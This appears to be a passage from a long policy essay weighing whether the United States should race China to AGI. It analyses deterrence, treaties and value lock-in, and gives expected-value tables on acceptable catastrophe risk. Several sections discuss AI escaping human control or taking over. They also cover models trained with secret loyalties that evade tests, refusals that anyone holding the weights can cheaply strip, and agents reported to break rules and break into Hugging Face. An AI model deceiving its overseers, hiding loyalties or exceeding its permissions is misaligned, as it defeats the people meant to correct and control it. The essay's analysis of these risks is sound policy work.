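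The two governments could therefore agree only on terms that both prefer to no treaty. Fearon thinks the United States and China may share an interest in keeping AGI-designed chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, much as the superpowers once wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They might also agree not to attack each other's data centres, or agree on how to divide up space. Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to competitive elections, and Washington wouldn't accept Chinese censorship.

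*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow into larger ones, possibly quite quickly, until the enforcer controls all serious weapons on both sides. This would create a permanent world order without conquest, and nuclear deterrence wouldn't prevent it because both nuclear powers would have consented. The terms would reflect each side's strength when it signed, so a lead in AI could get a country much better terms. But they might not be what either population wanted. The essay warns that if the AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders could divide the world between themselves and leave everyone else with nothing.

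### How far the leader's order would reach

If rivals keep their nuclear deterrents, the leader's influence would depend mostly on how well other countries could protect themselves. A nuclear-armed rival could keep its own government, models and laws, so an American lead would do little for the people in China and Russia whom advocates of racing most want to free from authoritarian AI.

The leader would have little advantage over a country that came second in setting AI rules at home. It could influence AI rules in allied countries, mainly while its AGI had no competitor.

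The leader could achieve the most in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no protector. Slightly more than half of the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons, though the United States already protects many of those countries. The leader could set conditions for the unprotected countries' access to AGI, or even replace their governments by force. But the runner-up would compete for the same countries with its own AGI and offers of protection, so the leader would have to act within a year or two or rely on something that outlasted its lead.

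Only two of the routes could turn such a lead into a permanent global order. In one, the leader keeps its technology from spreading for long enough to outgrow everyone else and occupy most of the solar system. By then, its rivals' nuclear weapons may no longer protect them. In the other, its rivals sign a treaty that they expect to bind them permanently. The first route would take much longer than 24 months unless growth became explosive. The second would give the leader a better bargain, but not a free choice of values and rules.

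## Whose values a winner would install, and whether they would be better

A leader strong enough to shape other countries would improve the world only if it had better values than its rival. Advocates of racing usually argue that American values are better by comparing American ideals with the Chinese government's conduct. But the ideals in the US Constitution, the opinions of American voters and the wishes of whoever controls the first AGI may all differ. If the AGI followed anyone's wishes, it would follow its controller's.

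### Why a democracy might do better

In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, asked whether anyone had ever justified the assumption that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. The contributor was a citizen of neither country. Several replies to the post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (the initials stand for the Chinese Communist Party and the US government), defended the assumption on the grounds that American judges, journalists, voters and independent organisations can all obstruct an official who misuses AI, while the Party faces much weaker opposition. One participant also expected a Chinese project to hide its accidents and reckless decisions, as the Party suppressed information about the origins of Covid-19, so that other countries would learn less from them.

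Elections would also let Americans respond to AGI's effects as they appeared. If it put most of them out of work, they could elect a government that taxed AGI and paid everyone an income. China's leaders might adopt the same policies, but citizens couldn't vote them out if they didn't.

MacAskill adds in his Forethought essay that people often improve their moral views because they have to defend them against opponents, and a dictator never has to listen to an opponent. He also thinks people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so they might do far worse things with it than a randomly chosen person would.

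Under a dictatorship, people with different moral views also lose the chance to bargain. Suppose half of humanity wants to keep the Earth wild and the other half wants as many happy people as possible. If they could settle space, they could leave the Earth to nature and build cities elsewhere, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A dictator who cared about only one of these goals would have no reason to make the deal.

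These arguments for democratic institutions don't depend on Western culture being superior. Taiwan has much the same cultural heritage as mainland China and is now a lively democracy, though it spent almost four decades under martial law before its rulers lifted it. If an AGI had enforced one-party rule there, Taiwan might never have become democratic. A permanent dictatorship would be much worse than an ordinary one because it would prevent this kind of change.

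### Why people elsewhere might disagree

A government answers mainly to people who can vote it out. Someone in Kenya or Peru can't vote in American elections, and a country that led in AGI would have the most power over countries like these, which have no nuclear weapons. So American democracy gives the least protection to the people an American AGI could most easily harm.

Experience of the two countries may not lead people elsewhere to favour the United States. It has invaded Afghanistan and Iraq this century, while China's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979, so people who live far from both have had more reason to fear an American attack than a Chinese one. But China's restraint may only reflect its weakness, since until recently it couldn't have fought a large war far from home. Its treatment of Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where it does have the power to act, is a bad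 sign for how it might treat others once it was stronger.

The participants also disagreed about which government would share AGI's wealth more fairly. One favoured China, because decades of American productivity growth have mostly enriched people who were already rich. Another replied that Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality but opposes what he calls "welfarism" and would rather invest in industry than help households buy more. Neither record is much evidence of how either government would act if it had enough wealth to support everyone, since being generous would then cost it very little.

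Superintelligence might make the differences between human governments unimportant if it developed its own goals, since nobody designed those governments for beings far more intelligent than people. But if it reliably obeyed its owners, their political system would matter more than ever, because no practical difficulty would be left to restrain them.

### What Beijing says in its own defence

The Chinese government calls its system "whole-process people's democracy" in a December 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*. It argues that people should judge a democracy by whether they have a say between elections and whether the government solves their problems, and it points to public consultation on new laws and the end of extreme poverty.

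Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a more independent argument for combining an elected chamber with one that selects its members for ability and character, partly because voters neglect people who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations. His proposal doesn't describe how China works now, but his criticism of elections applies strongly to AGI, because most of the people AGI would affect are foreigners or not yet born.

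One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* says that Americans remove a bad leader through individual votes, while in China the masses are supposed to correct the system by pushing the Party to change course. An older version of this idea is the mandate of heaven, under which an oppressive emperor loses the right to rule and his subjects may rebel.

The Chinese Communist Party did change course after Mao's death, so this account has some support. But people can pressure a government only if it has something to fear from them, and a government with loyal AI police would have much less to fear. Elections are vulnerable in a similar way. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to keep him there, and robots might not refuse. The American system has more obstacles to a seizure of power, but AGI could weaken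 many of them too.

### How far the two publics differ

Surveys give some idea of what people in China and the United States would want from AGI. In the 2017 to 2022 round of the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in dozens of countries, more than nine in ten Chinese respondents said security mattered more than freedom, while about seven in ten Americans chose freedom. About 95% of Chinese respondents said they had confidence in their national government, compared with a third of Americans. Chinese respondents were also much more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

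Some Chinese survey respondents probably didn't say what they thought of the government. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in a 2024 study. They gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Only some lists included a statement of support for the Party, so the difference in the average count showed what share of people agreed with it without anyone revealing their own answer. Support was over 90% when the researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% with this method.

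Comparisons of charitable giving are even harder to interpret. The Charities Aid Foundation's 2016 comparison put individual donations at 1.44% of GDP in the United States and 0.03% in China, the lowest of the 24 countries covered. These figures don't include what people give to relatives, and countries differ in how much they rely on charities.

In an online survey in several countries, researchers asked people whether they would create a system of unbearable, eternal punishment for those who deserved it. Roughly 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10% to 14% of Americans consistently endorsed the idea. The researchers excluded almost two thirds of the original sample, mostly for careless or inconsistent answers, so the small gap between countries may not be real. A sizeable minority in both countries seems to want something that an AGI might one day be able to provide, which is more worrying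 than the gap between them.

The difference over freedom and security is large enough to matter, though it doesn't show that either public is morally better. Surveys also can't measure what people would want if they had more time to think, or could hear arguments that their government now suppresses. An AGI would reflect public opinion only if the people who controlled it cared what the public thought.

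### Harm to people now and effects on the long run

China's present abuses are a strong reason not to want its government to rule anyone else. They are a weaker reason for the United States to race, because an American lead wouldn't free people in Xinjiang while China kept its nuclear weapons. An American lead might protect people in other countries, if it kept those countries from coming under Chinese control or buying Chinese surveillance systems.

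The comparison between American and Chinese leadership could look quite different over a very long period. If the Chinese Communist Party came to dominate the world and its rule became permanent, it might repress people less, because it would no longer fear protest. An AGI might also plan an economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions. Under these assumptions, most people might be healthy, rich and fairly content.

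This optimistic picture may be wrong. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt secure, and the freedom to criticise a government that nobody can change is worth less than the freedom to replace it. Many people also value rights and self-government in themselves, not only because they make people happier. If that view is correct, a comfortable dictatorship would still be a serious loss.

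Even someone who cares only about happiness should worry about the moral improvements that would never happen. Over the past few centuries, reformers have persuaded many societies to care about slaves, women, religious minorities and, to some extent, animals. If future people create enormous numbers of conscious digital minds, persuading society to care about them too could matter more than anything the Party does to humans. A society that lets people argue for unpopular moral views seems more likely to be persuaded. But America's factory farms show that even a free society can take a very long time to act on such arguments.

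In the Forethought essay, MacAskill responds to people who think it is hopeless to predict whether the distant future would be better under American or Chinese leadership. He says most of them do expect a future run by AI that had overthrown humanity to be worse than one run by people, and he sees no strong reason to allow that judgment but rule out one about American and Chinese leadership. He is right that uncertainty about the distant future doesn't force us to be neutral. But believing that democracy is somewhat better on average doesn't justify much confidence about what a particular American government would do with AGI.

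### Who would decide inside the winning country

If an American company built AGI first, the government of the day might decide the AGI's values, since it would be unlikely to leave a private company in charge of something it considered as important as the atomic bomb. A lead of 12 to 24 months is shorter than a presidential term, so one president might hold office throughout. The AGI's values would then depend heavily on who had happened to win the last election. Voters could punish that president later, but by then he might have made some of his choices very hard to reverse.

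The company's executives might choose the AI's values instead, especially if they understood what they had built before officials did. Amodei, who runs such a company, thinks AI companies could abuse their power by brainwashing their millions of users, though he notes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Some executives have described generous plans for sharing AI's benefits. But nobody elected them, and they might change their plans once they no longer needed customers, investors or the government's approval.

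Control could also pass to a foreign government. Amodei worries that less democratic countries with large data centres could seize them and run the AI there for their own purposes. He thinks these countries pose less danger than ones that can develop advanced AI themselves.

A small group inside the government or the company could also take control illegally. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could make this easier.

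Aschenbrenner and Amodei see the first danger in autocracies. An elected head of state could also replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed only him, and then seize power without having to persuade anyone.

Someone who helped to train a model could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it served them while appearing to serve everyone. Tests might miss this, and the model could spread through the army and the civil service before that person made use of its loyalty. The model could build the same loyalty into other models it helped to develop.

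A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. They might use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack other people's computers while the rest of the country had only older systems. A race could encourage this, since a US government that wanted to keep its AGI secret from China would have to keep it secret from most Americans too.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, including coups by their own executives, and to check models for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to tighten security so that insiders can't tamper with training, and to give several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities. They want governments to write such requirements into law and their contracts. An army could buy AI from several companies, so that one secretly disloyal model couldn't control all its weapons.

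These checks would make a coup harder, but some are easy to undo. A model's refusal to help with a coup comes mostly from its last stage of training, which anyone who holds the weights can change for fairly little money. Checks that depend on several people or companies are more promising, because a plotter would have to defeat all of them. But they slow decisions and spread knowledge of the system more widely, so a government that believes it is in a race will be tempted to drop them.

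Amodei thinks AI could help someone seize power by surprise in a democracy, because laws written for human soldiers and investigators don't account for what AI can do. He therefore proposes that fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarizes his general rule that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The rule is sensible, but the government meant to follow it would also decide what counts as too similar.

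The last possibility is that the AGI would pursue goals its designers never intended, which would make the winning country's values irrelevant. Some participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thought the United States was less likely to let this happen, since far more of its researchers work on controlling very advanced AI. Another pointed to a 2024 report by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, which found that Chinese experts also discuss the danger, including the risk of extinction. An American advantage in safety research would help only if American developers applied that research before they deployed AGI.

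All this makes an American victory less valuable than a simple comparison of democracy with dictatorship suggests. Suppose a future under a democratically controlled AGI is worth 100, and a future under a small group of rulers is worth 40, whether they are American or Chinese. If an American victory guaranteed democratic control, it would be worth 60 more than a Chinese one. Now suppose there is a 20% chance, whichever country wins, that the AGI escapes human control. If it doesn't, there is a 25% chance that a small group takes over in Washington. The advantage of an American victory falls to

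0.8 × 0.75 × 60 = 36

An American victory is still better under these invented numbers, but the advantage has fallen by two fifths. The calculation also shows that Americans could increase the value of winning by protecting their own institutions, without widening their lead over China.

### Amodei's coalition and Tegmark's objection

Amodei accepts that democracies might abuse AI but still wants them to lead. In his January essay, he supports giving them the tools to defeat autocracies because he doesn't think there is "any other way". Ukraine's use of drones against Russia shows why a democracy might need such weapons. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he sees some chance of an agreement on biological weapons, since dictators don't want a massive terrorist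 attack either.

Amodei's entente strategy doesn't require the coalition's technical lead to last. In the passage Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, Amodei hoped that even a temporary advantage could lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed, with democracies permanently ahead.

Tegmark's main objection is that the coalition would probably lose control of the AGI it built. China would respond to a Western race by racing too, and both sides would neglect safety. He calls this a suicide race because both sides would suffer enormous losses as soon as either built AGI, whereas a country can gain by winning an ordinary arms race. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also thinks most alignment work only teaches models what not to say, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He expects the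 result to be an "eternal 1984", with a machine as Big Brother, rather than an eternal 1991.

Tegmark's alternative is to develop only AI that people can control, which he calls tool AI. It could discover drugs, drive cars and teach children. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft, and would ban AGI until its developers could show that it was safe. He wants them to prove this with numbers, just as regulators already require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour. He expects China and the United States to adopt such standards because neither wants to lose control of its own AI, and then to press other countries to follow. He argues that both would gain more from the resulting prosperity than either could by taking over the world.

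Governments would see these standards as in their interest only if they shared Tegmark's view of the danger. A government that thought it could control AGI would have a reason to build it in secret while its rivals waited. Tegmark also says little about repression, which tool AI wouldn't prevent, because a dictator would want a surveillance system that did exactly what he told it to.

A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggests that the central question is whether losing control of AI is more likely, and more dangerous, than permanent authoritarian rule. If humans will probably keep control, the main worry should be which humans they are. If a race will probably end in loss of control, it hardly matters whose values the winner meant to install. This helps explain why Tegmark and Amodei reach such different conclusions.

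In a later post, Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to build it first. Other groups can make the same argument, including a Chinese company that trusts its own judgment more than Washington's.

### Leaving the future open

People could try to keep any present set of values from becoming permanent, rather than choosing between locking in American values and locking in Chinese ones. If the rulers of 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery would still be legal in much of the world and women would be unable to vote. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as wrong, and nobody can be certain which ones.

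One way to keep the future open is to have a single political order that people can keep revising, which is close to what Aschenbrenner says he wants from democracy. But such an order can stop being open. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that refusing to lock in your values might seem reckless if it left society free to turn fascist later. A fascist could say the same about leaving society free to become democratic, so anyone in power can use this argument to justify keeping power, whatever their values.

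An open society needs some protection against people who would close it. It could build its military robots to refuse any order to cancel an election or keep a defeated leader in office, and leave every other question to voters. That would also be lock-in, though very narrow. MacAskill warns that even a few minimal norms could lead to much more thorough control over time. Whoever interprets the rule against closing society could accuse their opponents of breaking it, so several independent bodies should share the power to interpret it. The society would also need some way to correct the rule, and a patient enemy might learn to exploit that process.

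Another way is to have several political orders side by side. If one of them makes a terrible moral mistake, the others don't have to repeat it, and their example may eventually persuade its people to change. While nuclear deterrence lasts, the great powers are likely to live in such a world whether they want to or not. Competition between them could also prevent the decay that Hanson expects in a world government.

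This arrangement mainly protects governments, and it may do little for the people who live under them. Several permanent dictatorships could exist side by side, as in Amodei's Orwellian example, each blocking news from abroad and stopping its citizens from leaving, so that other countries could offer those citizens neither an example nor a refuge. A small society with enough computing power could also abuse vast numbers of digital minds, and its neighbours might be unable to stop it. MacAskill himself leaves open whether a permanent balance of power would be good or bad overall.

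A world of several orders would be better with at least a few shared rules, such as a right to emigrate and a ban on torturing any conscious being. Governments would have to agree to those rules, and some would refuse. A democracy that led in AI could offer other governments more in return for agreeing. But a democracy could protect its own openness without being first, if it had AI good enough to resist coercion and institutions strong enough to stop its leaders from misusing that AI. Amodei would doubt that second place is safe, because he worries about a runaway lead.

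## Whether the prize justifies racing

Racing could be a mistake even for a country with better values than its rival. Whether it is depends on how much of the future the winner would shape, how much racing improves the country's chance of winning, and how much danger racing adds. Nobody knows these numbers, but a rough calculation shows which matter most.

### How much risk the prize is worth

Suppose the future is worth 1 to a country if its own side shapes it, 0.6 if its rival does, and 0 after a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently puts AI in control. These and all later numbers are illustrative. Coming first may not fully settle which side shapes the future, so let d, from 0 to 1, measure how far it does. Without a catastrophe, the future is then worth 0.8 + 0.2d to the country that comes first and 0.8 − 0.2d to the one that comes second. These values are 1 and 0.6 when d is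 1, and both are 0.8 when d is 0 because the order then makes no difference.

Without a race, each country has a 50% chance of being first and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The future is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average, whatever d is. If one country races, its chance of being first rises to 80% and the risk of catastrophe rises to r. The future is now worth

(1 − r) × (0.8 + 0.12d)

The 0.12d is the 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of being first, multiplied by 0.4d, the difference in value between coming first and coming second. Racing breaks even when the full expression equals 0.72. If d is 1, r is then 21.7%, so the country should accept at most 11.7 extra percentage points of risk. If d is 0.1, it should accept at most 1.3. The table also gives the limits for someone who thinks a future shaped by the rival would be worth nothing, which makes the two outcomes 0.5 ±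 0.5d.

| How far coming first settles the outcome (d) | Most extra risk worth accepting, if the rival's future is worth 0.6 | The same, if the rival's future is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 points | 33.8 points |
| 0.5 | 6.3 points | 20.8 points |
| 0.25 | 3.3 points | 11.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.3 points | 5.1 points |

The limits fall so quickly because racing endangers the whole future to improve only part of it. With d at 0.1 and the rival's future worth 0.6, racing raises the value of a world that survives from 0.8 to 0.812, or by 1.5%. That gain isn't worth giving up more than about 1.5% of the world's chance of surviving.

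The figure 11.7 appears twice in the table because two different sets of beliefs justify accepting the same amount of risk. One is that the winner decides everything but the rival's future would be tolerable. The other is that the rival's future would be worthless but coming first settles only a quarter of the outcome. People who seem to be arguing about China may therefore actually disagree about how much a winner could do.

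In the right-hand column, the rival's victory is counted as being as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in a race to superintelligence, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The table shows how they could reach that conclusion, but if d is 0.1, even they should accept only about 5 extra percentage points of risk.

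If a country can't conquer its rival, and other countries can replace its models and rules, d would probably be low. But d can be an average over several possibilities. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader will turn its lead into a permanent world order, and that coming first otherwise settles 5% of the outcome, should use a d of just under 0.1. If the chance of a permanent order were 20%, d would be 0.24 and the limit would be about 3 points. An advocate of racing can therefore think a permanent order is unlikely, as long as they also think racing adds very little risk.

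The calculation leaves out the benefits of getting AGI sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, which is a reason to move quickly no matter who gets there first. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would give this more weight than someone who cares equally about all future generations and so would hardly mind a few years' delay.

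### How much risk racing adds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. If racing did add 15 percentage points of risk, it would be worthwhile only for someone who thought the rival's future worthless and put d above a third. But the 15% figure comes from surveys about advanced AI in general, in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from racing.

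Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain more clearly why a race would add risk. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers can control systems at least as capable as their best ones. Developers use tests to tell when their systems are about to become too capable to control, and they then have to stop. Much of today's safety research is devoted to such tests, but they are of little use to a company or government that feels it can't risk stopping.

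A race also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long before a better model replaces the last. Advocates of speed answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study and could soon have AI do much of their work, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. That may be true, but a racing country would have to devote AI to safety research that it could otherwise use to get further ahead, and competition makes that choice harder.

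Rendall and colleagues cite recent evidence that developers don't fully control even today's systems, including reports on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent that breaks rules to do well in a test is still a long way from one that takes over the world. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

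Solving alignment would prevent only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. A small group could still misuse an obedient AGI, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Several smaller shocks could break institutions that might have recovered from any one of them. Because their competitors were doing the same, companies and governments could keep handing decisions to well-behaved AI systems until people no longer controlled anything important. Preventing these disasters would take laws, treaties and changes in how institutions work. AI can't speed up these changes much, and a secret race would leave the public little chance to discuss them.

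Nuclear deterrence reduces the prize more than it reduces the danger of war. A country may fear that its weapons wouldn't survive a first strike even if they would, and Rendall and colleagues point out that such fears could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. Because governments can't count each other's AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, both sides might expect to win a war. A country that was falling behind might also let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips, a race would also make a crisis there more dangerous.

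Deterrence also gives no protection against an AI that has escaped human control, because such an AI, unlike a government, would have no cities to lose.

### When a bigger prize means a bigger danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence let its owner overpower every other country, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would be disastrous because it could defeat any army sent against it. The few people in charge of it could also overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

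All this assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Without that advantage, rivals would have less reason to attack and a runaway system might do less damage, but there would also be less to win. The argument works best against advocates like Aschenbrenner, who promise that the winner will dominate the world and say little about what rivals would do to prevent it.

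Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence. The government is close to succeeding and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of the system. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it prefers the 10% risk.

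If nuclear deterrents survive, the same government should probably make the opposite choice. Suppose coming second would cost the United States only a tenth as much as extinction, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If extinction costs 1, building the system costs 0.1, and holding back costs only

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.038

### How racing affects the rival

In the first calculation, racing raised a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. That is plausible only if the rival doesn't speed up in response. If the rival does, and the country's chance rises only to 60%, the country should accept at most 4.3 extra percentage points of risk when d is 1, and less than half a point when d is 0.1. If both countries speed up equally and end up back at 50%, neither gains anything from the extra risk.

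Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to AGI now, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Researchers still move between the leading labs and countries, companies still publish the weights of many advanced models, and governments pay for little of the most advanced work. Even Washington has been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues mention this plan, which the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, uses to argue against a pause. The plan belongs to one company, but it could become part of a national race if Beijing decided that China had to win.

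Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in their model of the race to account for their objections. Because of the added risk, if both countries race, each now gets 1 instead of 2. Because a lead may not bring domination, a country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, the same as it would get if both held back. But a country that holds back alone still gets 0, so a country does better by racing unless it is certain that its rival will hold back.

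Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make restraint much easier. Two countries that hold back get 10 each, two that race get 1 each, and if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They call this a trust dilemma because each country prefers to hold back if it trusts the other enough.

The trust required falls from certainty to one in nine only because the two papers use different numbers, so neither model proves that restraint is rational. A surviving nuclear deterrent again favours restraint, because a side that holds back alone loses less.

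Roussel and colleagues vary the payoffs more systematically. When two countries are level, both race if they don't think a catastrophe would be too harmful, and both pause if they think it would be harmful enough. In between, they may both prefer a pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing. If the winner gains a smaller advantage, a pause becomes rational even when a catastrophe would be less harmful, just as a smaller d lowers the limits in the table. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also favours a pause, since the country behind can't be confident that a sprint would succeed.

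### Letting a lead grow or spending it on safety

Advocates of racing can reply that a lead doesn't have to be decisive to be valuable. The leader's companies earn more, buy more chips, build better models and earn more again, while other countries get used to the leader's standards. These small advantages could eventually add up to a large d.

Katzke and Futerman answer this in a footnote. They think rivals would see a slow defeat coming and could attack or spy on the leader long before it was complete, and that gradual gains would spread across borders. They are convincing about spying and the spread of gains, but nuclear deterrence makes a rival unlikely to attack over slightly faster growth. The advocates' reply therefore somewhat strengthens the case for racing, but perhaps not enough to justify it. If compounding raised d from 0.1 to 0.25, a country that valued its rival's future at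 0.6 should still accept only 3.3 extra points of risk.

Aschenbrenner also replies that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment. If this worked well enough, it would settle the argument. Suppose a race doubles the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, but the winner can bring it back to 10% by pausing at the right moment. Racing then adds no risk, so it is worthwhile even for a small prize.

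The winner would need to have a lead, notice when to use it and be willing to give it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would be willing, since the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI but shown little concern for alignment. The lead might also disappear during the pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to have reached only the second or third of five levels of security, and that only the fifth would stop the most determined attacks by a powerful state. If China stole the paused model, it could continue from where the Americans stopped.

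These two replies also conflict. A country that spends a year of its lead on safety can't spend the same year letting its advantage grow. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for might be enough for one of these purposes but probably not for both.

### A rival that races anyway

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country behind may keep racing while the leader pauses. Suppose a rival races whatever anyone else does, and its haste alone raises the risk of catastrophe to 20%. Racing too would raise a country's chance of being first from 20% to 50%. If the rival's future is worth 0.6, racing breaks even when it adds 12 percentage points of risk if d is 1, or 1.2 points if d is 0.1.

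These limits are almost the same as before, but joining a race probably adds less risk than starting one. If a reckless rival is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway, a second reckless developer may not make things much worse. Racing looks most reasonable in this case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no government can be certain that its rival will race no matter what, and that a country can make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself. They take no position on what a country should do if it did have that certainty.

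Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence in which each great power would be ready to disable any rival project that comes too close to superintelligence. Each would start with secret sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. This could buy time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would last. Better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. If cyber defences also improved, only missiles would be left, and a missile strike on a nuclear power could start a war.

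When d is small, coming second does a country little harm, so it has more reason to hold back for a few months, watch what its rival does and speed up later if it has to. Waiting is too risky if coming second means defeat.

### Sharing influence by bargaining

If neither country can conquer the other, they could agree to divide control over AI's values and rules instead of racing for it. Americans probably care most about how AI affects America, and China's leaders about how it affects China. Each country can already regulate AI at home, and other countries could buy from both if American and Chinese systems were compatible. Suppose such an agreement gave each side a future worth 0.9, which is above the 0.8 midpoint because each would get what it cared about most. Even if the winner of a race would decide everything, racing would then justify only about 2 extra points of risk instead of 11.7.

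Washington and Beijing could share part of the prize by each setting the rules for its own market. No text about Taiwan's status would satisfy both, but they wouldn't need to agree on one. Influence over other countries is harder to share fairly. The two powers could agree on spheres of influence, again without giving a vote to the people living in them, who have the most to lose.

Rules against shared dangers should be the easiest to agree on, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They think governments should share solutions to alignment in the same way. But those devices only prevent unauthorized use, while research that makes AI obey its owner would also help a government that wanted loyal AI police. The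 United States could start by sharing methods for testing dangerous models, which would be less useful for repression than methods for training obedient ones.

Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping to the agreement. Although inspections can reveal military secrets, Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about limits on superintelligence, because training it would take data centres large enough for satellites to see and no country's economy would depend on it yet. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less computing power. Their distinction between superintelligence projects and ordinary AI also looks weaker in 2026, since the models that write software for businesses now help build their own successors.

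Rules for products are easier to check than limits on research. Anyone who can use a model can test whether it refuses to help with a biological weapon, but they can't tell what its developer is training in private. Bargaining may therefore work well for rules on how countries sell and use AI, but less well for a promise not to race.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), by the news agency ANI, lists the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. In January, Amodei had been sceptical of most international cooperation on AI.

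Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. This is some evidence that rivals will reciprocate restraint, but evaluators slow a company down only if it acts on what they find. Both companies are also American and subject to the same laws, so the example is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond.

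Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Rendall and colleagues note that a month earlier he had written about the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals. President Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues list his administration among the critics who oppose regulating AI because competitors might gain ground.

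The public seems more cautious than the president. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They think rising public and expert concern makes a pause more likely, because governments act on the risk they perceive. So far, the American government has mostly worried about losing the race.

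### The talks between Washington and Beijing

About two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House had said the two leaders agreed on the American term.

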